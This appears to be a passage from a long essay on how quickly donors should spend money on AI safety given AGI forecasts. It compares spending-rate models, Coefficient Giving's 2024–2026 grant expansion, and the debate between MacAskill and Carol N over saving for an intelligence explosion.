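The value of leftover money is probably the main reason. Dickens reports that his rates were much higher when he gave it no value, as Cook and Corlouer do. His later model is another sign of how much this matters. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that his money will not matter after AI transforms the world, and spreads his donations evenly over the time until then. If that time is equally likely to be five or ten years, he spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, so he gives 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

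With a median of seven years until AGI, this method has him give about 20% in the first year. That is more than the 14% a year he would give if he knew AGI was seven years away, because a short deadline raises the yearly amount by more than an equally unlikely long one lowers it. With a median of ten years, he would give about 14%, nearly three times the 2021 model's 5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later model ignores investment returns and doesn't account for how much research is needed.

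The models also differ in how money becomes research. In the 2021 model, the donor can buy any amount of research instantly, so the donor loses nothing by waiting as long as AGI has not arrived. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder cannot cheaply make up later for a year of low spending. Their funder also faces a rising price for influence and has capital that grows much faster than the stock market. All three differences raise their spending rates above Dickens's.

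The disagreement matters for a donor who expected AGI around 2050. Good Ventures was giving away between 1% and 2% of its capital a year, not far below Dickens's 3% peak but well below every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table. Long timelines can therefore justify a rate close to that of Good Ventures, but only if the donor also has good uses for the money after AGI.

### What the models leave out

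Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values, spending at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more than that. For example, he based the 3% yearly loss in the value of research on a guess that between 1% and 30% of research on large language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Even the most optimistic end of that range, 30%, implies a loss of about 4% a year over the 28 years to 2050. At 3% a year, it would take about 38 years for the value to fall to 30%.

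Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by outsiders, such as academics these donors don't fund. The omission matters most if AGI is far off, because outsiders then have more time to enter the field. The funder's spending schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot of research, and the model can safely ignore them if they do very little. The model also assumes that the funder cannot delay AGI, which rules out one of the main benefits that influence over policy might bring.

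Trammell objected more broadly that optimising the spending rate makes sense for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, as in his own model of patient and impatient funders. He said this partly explained why he had reached different conclusions. He also thought the model had errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he recommended it as a starting point for anyone willing to check it carefully. Cook thought that treating AI safety funders as a single funder was a good enough approximation because they shared a goal. That approximation is fair for Good Ventures but less so for a small donor.

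The alternative model that Cook and Corlouer present as further support for faster spending concerns how quickly a funder should use up a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and knowledge, on direct work that soon loses its value. In the model, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030. But a grant that trains researchers adds to the stock, so a donor could give money quickly and still count as saving. The model is therefore little guide to how fast to give money away, though it does support Ord's earlier advice to build up the field first.

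Neither model limits how much money the field can usefully spend. For the middle case, 12% of Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion is $480 million a year, at least four times what they thought donors were spending. With their exponent, four times the money produces 1.5 times as much new research, and more money always produces more research. One reader of the forum version thought that spending so much faster would clearly be a terrible idea, so he looked for the model's mistake. He suggested that extra spending might do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money, or that funders had already funded every worthwhile project.

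Cook and Corlouer accept part of this. They write that funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of projects that could use large sums, and that grantmakers could help by seeding new projects. One extension they suggest would give funders better returns for scaling up gradually than suddenly. In such a model, even a funder with long timelines might have reason to start early, because the first grants would create the projects and grantmakers that later spending depends on.

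## Faster spending and a new case for saving, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, forecasters came to expect AGI much sooner, and the largest AI safety donor began giving much faster. This is close to a test of whether donors spend faster when they expect AGI sooner, which the record up to 2021 could not provide. But donors' fortunes and the number of people seeking grants also changed in those years, so the faster giving may have had other causes.

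### The Future Fund

In February 2022 the founders of FTX launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. It gave money away quickly, partly by letting people outside its staff choose grants. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned.

By one rough recollection, the fund doubled the money available for AI safety while it lasted, and perhaps hundreds of people made career changes that made sense only if the money kept coming. Funding then fell back to about its old level, but more people were competing for it. If the field can fund 100 projects and good applications rise from 120 to 180, the share funded drops from 83% to 56% without any funder changing its mind about AGI. Technology shares, which made up most of Moskovitz's wealth, also fell sharply in 2022, so Open Philanthropy would probably have become choosier even if FTX had survived.

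The Future Fund's experience suggests that by 2022 a funder could find grantees quickly without first building a large staff. It is much weaker evidence that the money would have done a lot of good, because many of the new projects probably lost their funding before producing anything.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from late summer 2026, gives the clearest figures on faster spending.

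| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by late summer |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to get $68 million over three. But yearly funding has risen too. Epoch's new grant is more than double what it received over the previous four years, so its yearly funding has at least doubled and probably nearly tripled. A few very large grants also account for much of the total. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation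 called Resolution, is nearly as big as the 2024 figure.

As a share of the $22.5 billion that Todd attributed to Good Ventures in 2021, the AI commitments alone come to about 0.7% for 2024, 1.6% for 2025 and at least 4.4% for 2026. These percentages only roughly indicate the spending rate, because the fortune has changed since 2021 and Coefficient Giving now also advises other donors.

The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for spending faster. First, many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head also expects it sooner than before, after rapid progress in AI, the spread of AI agents that write code, and unprecedented revenue growth at AI companies. Second, many new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving wants to build them up before the new money arrives.

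The prospect of new donors has also led Coefficient Giving to expand its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year. Expecting AGI sooner is a much less direct reason to spend faster on farm animal welfare than on AI safety, so some of the increase in AI grants would probably have happened even if the forecasts had not changed. The head also thinks most of the AI work is worth doing even if AGI is a long way off.

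Coefficient Giving also changed its procedures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and 12 days after the first conversation Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million. Its staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, for instance to buy computing power or pay higher salaries. They also look for people who could start new organisations, through a programme called Project Tailwind.

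Two staff members led the project to speed up grantmaking in the spring of 2026. If a funder can remove that many steps in a few months, the steps did not put a fixed limit on how fast it could give. Karnofsky had treated slow, careful growth as necessary for good grantmaking, and it will take some years to find out whether the quicker grants are worse.

Even after these changes, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. A grantmaker there writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the organization hires one person fewer than planned, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. It routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer new staff than it wanted, and when a candidate turns down an offer, the post often stays empty.

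The growth of its technical safety team provides a rough test of this claim. The team about tripled in size over a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its grantmakers thought the money did about as much good per dollar as before. If they had already funded the best projects in 2024, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably worse ones. So there were probably good projects in 2024 that nobody had time to find or assess. But the grantmakers were judging their own work, and good projects may have become more common by 2025.

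There is good reason to think they had. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) described how progress in AI had given safety researchers better tools and drawn more qualified people into the field. Training programmes had also grown. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving funds, had put more than 4,500 people through its courses.

In the same appeal for donors, Coefficient Giving cited its review of 2024 and said it had been slow to act on the view that better AI systems were raising the returns to technical safety work, and that it was now "playing catch-up". The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund, had been making grants of this kind before Coefficient Giving scaled up.

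This was a different mistake from expecting AGI too late. Ord's reason for delay in 2014 was that researchers could not see clearly enough what would help. That reason gets weaker once they have capable systems to experiment on, even for someone whose expected date for AGI hasn't changed. The 2024 review also attributed the slow spending partly to the difficulty of hiring senior people. Neither explanation suggests that Coefficient Giving was deliberately saving money.

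Some critics thought the organisation was too cautious and could have spent ten times as much without running short of money. It has since increased its AI commitments about sixfold in two years, which makes the criticism look stronger than it did. But it made those commitments to a larger field, with more staff, and after much news about AI.

### How far the forecasts moved

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer used a Metaculus median of 2040 for AGI. In July 2026, the median for the site's question about the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The two figures may come from different questions, because Metaculus also has a question about a weaker kind of AGI, which had a July median of August 2028. If they come from the same question, the expected wait fell from about 18 years to a little over six.

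Other forecasts are much later. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their median answer was 2050. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave 2047. The institute's definition was demanding, since AI had to outperform a very good professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and this may partly explain the later dates.

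The table puts these dates into the simple conversion used earlier, with the same return and other risks.

| Forecast | Years to the median date | Best share to give each year if η is 1 | Best share if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 18 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 6 | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 24 | 3.3% | 4.2% |

With the Metaculus dates, the formula implies that a donor should give 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as in 2022. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 alone. The change in forecasts looks too small to explain all the extra spending, though the formula is crude and Cook and Corlouer's model would allow a bigger jump for some donors. Part of the rest is probably catching up, since Coefficient Giving thought it was already spending too slowly in 2024.

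It is also hard to separate the forecasts' effect on giving from the effects of everything else that changed. Better AI systems shortened people's timelines, but they also gave safety researchers something to study, brought new people into the field and made the owners of AI companies rich. Each of these is a reason for a donor to give more.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's timelines shortened a great deal. He told 80,000 Hours that he took human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously. He took the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI capabilities increase extremely fast, even more seriously. In 2026 he argued that large donors should save most of their money, even though the arguments of 2021 implied that shorter timelines were a reason to spend.

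He and Tom Davidson, a fellow researcher, made the case in a Forethought podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which presents it as early-stage research. They think a donor who expects transformative AI should also expect very high returns from AI investments, plausibly 10-fold to 100-fold growth, because the market has not priced in transformative AI. Over four years, tenfold growth would be about 78% a year and hundredfold growth more than 200% a year, compared with the 5% return in the earlier models.

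MacAskill and Davidson also reject the idea that donors must spend their money before AGI arrives. They think donors should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI can do the work that donors now struggle to hire people for. At $200,000 per researcher per year, $1 million pays for five researcher-years. If the money first grows tenfold, and AI then does the same work at a tenth of the price, it pays for 500. MacAskill and Davidson would use this labour for subjects such as defence against biological weapons, information security, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems) and neglected kinds of philosophy. They expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions do.

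If they are right, a shortage of grantmakers is a reason to wait, because AI will soon relieve it. Cook and Corlouer assumed nearly the opposite, that spending after a fire alarm would be slow and inefficient. Which view is right depends on how much time passes between AI that can do useful safety research and AI that is too powerful for the research to matter, and on whether anyone can trust the AI's work. A donor who pays an AI to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, needs that AI to be fairly well aligned already.

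MacAskill and Davidson raise several doubts of their own. New donors may crowd out the money that others saved. Spending very large sums quickly may attract grifters or distort a field, and a richer world may offer philanthropists worse opportunities. Savers may also stop caring about their original purpose, so Forethought suggests that they irrevocably hand their money to an independent foundation with a constitution. MacAskill and Davidson think the argument for saving is much weaker for small donors, presumably because there are enough good projects today to use all of a small donor's money.

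MacAskill seems to worry most that giving well at scale may depend on lessons that people can only learn one after another. Suppose a funder has to start an organisation, watch it for a year and correct its mistakes, then repeat the whole process twice. That takes three years, and cheap AI labour may not shorten it much. This is Ord's point about serial depth applied to grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's experience gives this worry some support, because it has spent a year and a half changing how it works and is still short of people.

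In a draft he showed to a few people, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Counting from the summer of 2026, that is about 1.5% of the starting sum each year, close to the rate at which Good Ventures was giving in 2021. Someone who expected AGI around 2055 and someone who thinks it could come around 2030 can therefore arrive at almost the same spending rate, if they disagree about what money can buy near AGI and afterwards.

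### Whether holders of AI shares should sell and give now

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argued that the 5% should be more like 30% to 50%. The essay first appeared in the newsletter of Manifund, a project-funding platform that would benefit if donors gave faster.

The main objection is that other likely donors already own AI shares. In Carol N's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all the funding, or wait until it has grown to $10 billion. By then, other donors who would have given $100 billion a year can give $1 trillion a year, because they hold the same kind of shares. The donor who waits therefore provides 1% of the funding instead of 50%. A higher return on the shares would not raise that percentage, because the other donors would earn it too.

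The example probably exaggerates how much other people will give. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic, another AI company, at perhaps $400 billion. Giving $100 billion a year would use up a quarter of that annually, and much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. If these donors gave 5% a year, or $20 billion, the patient donor's money would still make up only about 5% of the funding after growing tenfold, a tenth of the share available today.

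The conclusion also depends on how quickly the value of extra funding diminishes. Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, which is close to the logarithmic rule in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If the good done instead rises with the square root of total funding, giving now in the original example does about 2.6 times as much good as waiting for a tenfold return. With a hundredfold return, waiting does slightly more good. So the prospect of rich new donors is a strong argument against saving, but not a decisive one for someone who believes the highest estimates of the return.

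Many readers would doubt these returns. One reader of the version Manifund published doubted that they could be so easy to get, since anyone who could reliably earn them should compete with the best trading firms. MacAskill and Davidson answer that most investors don't yet take transformative AI seriously. That may be true, but the donors in Carol N's example do take it seriously and have already invested accordingly.

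Carol N also thinks that giving now creates better opportunities for later. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice. MacAskill agrees that such spending will often look best, and he doesn't want donors to stop giving. In the podcast he estimated today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 while turning down many good proposals. Its staff may overrate their grants, but they have seen the proposals, and their experience suggests that MacAskill's figure is too low.

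Carol N argues that donors could spend more, citing the $20 billion that people will spend on the 2026 American elections and joking about buying a college. These examples show that large sums are easy to spend, but a donor also needs some reason to think that an extra $100 million in an election would do much good.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment under the essay, argued more bluntly against saving. He thought saved money would come too late if AI had already killed everyone or people had lost control of it. If things were going well, funding would be plentiful and the best chances to influence events would have passed. He added that buying AI shares may bring the danger sooner. Carol N replied in MacAskill's defence that he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. A donor who wants to improve those futures may find it easier to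 see what to do once the intelligence explosion has begun. This defence gives much less reason to save to a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may come before the money is spent.

Some employees of AI companies intend to give away part of their shares. People who want them to sell now argue that good projects are short of money today, and that a project funded this year can hire people and be ready to use larger sums in two years. Employees can also pay for work that Good Ventures will not fund. In 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Policy groups also benefit from having many funders, and some need donors whose politics match their own.

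Some people who urge donors to give soon also warn that the new money may arrive late. Pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding, and shareholders may be unable to sell until some time after a company goes public. A delay would leave projects short of money in the meantime, but it would also weaken the crowding argument. If the other donors never give, donors who saved will not have to compete with them, and the remaining reason to give early will be that people and organisations need time to become useful.

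The best reason to hold the shares a little longer is that donors may learn which projects are worth funding. Some people who put money into donor-advised funds later regretted it, because they came to think that the best opportunities were political, and such funds can give only to charities. In one calculation with invented numbers, $1 given to a donor's favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 given to it in a year. The donor may have found something better by then, so $1.40 that can go anywhere is worth as much as that $1.70. On these numbers, the donor should keep the shares only if they expect the shares to grow by more than 40% in the year.

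Tenfold growth in four years, or about 78% a year, would exceed that threshold. But the $1.70 figure already depends on how much money other donors will have next year, and many of them own the same shares. If the shares grow by 78% in the next year, a dollar given today may turn out to be worth much more than $1.70.
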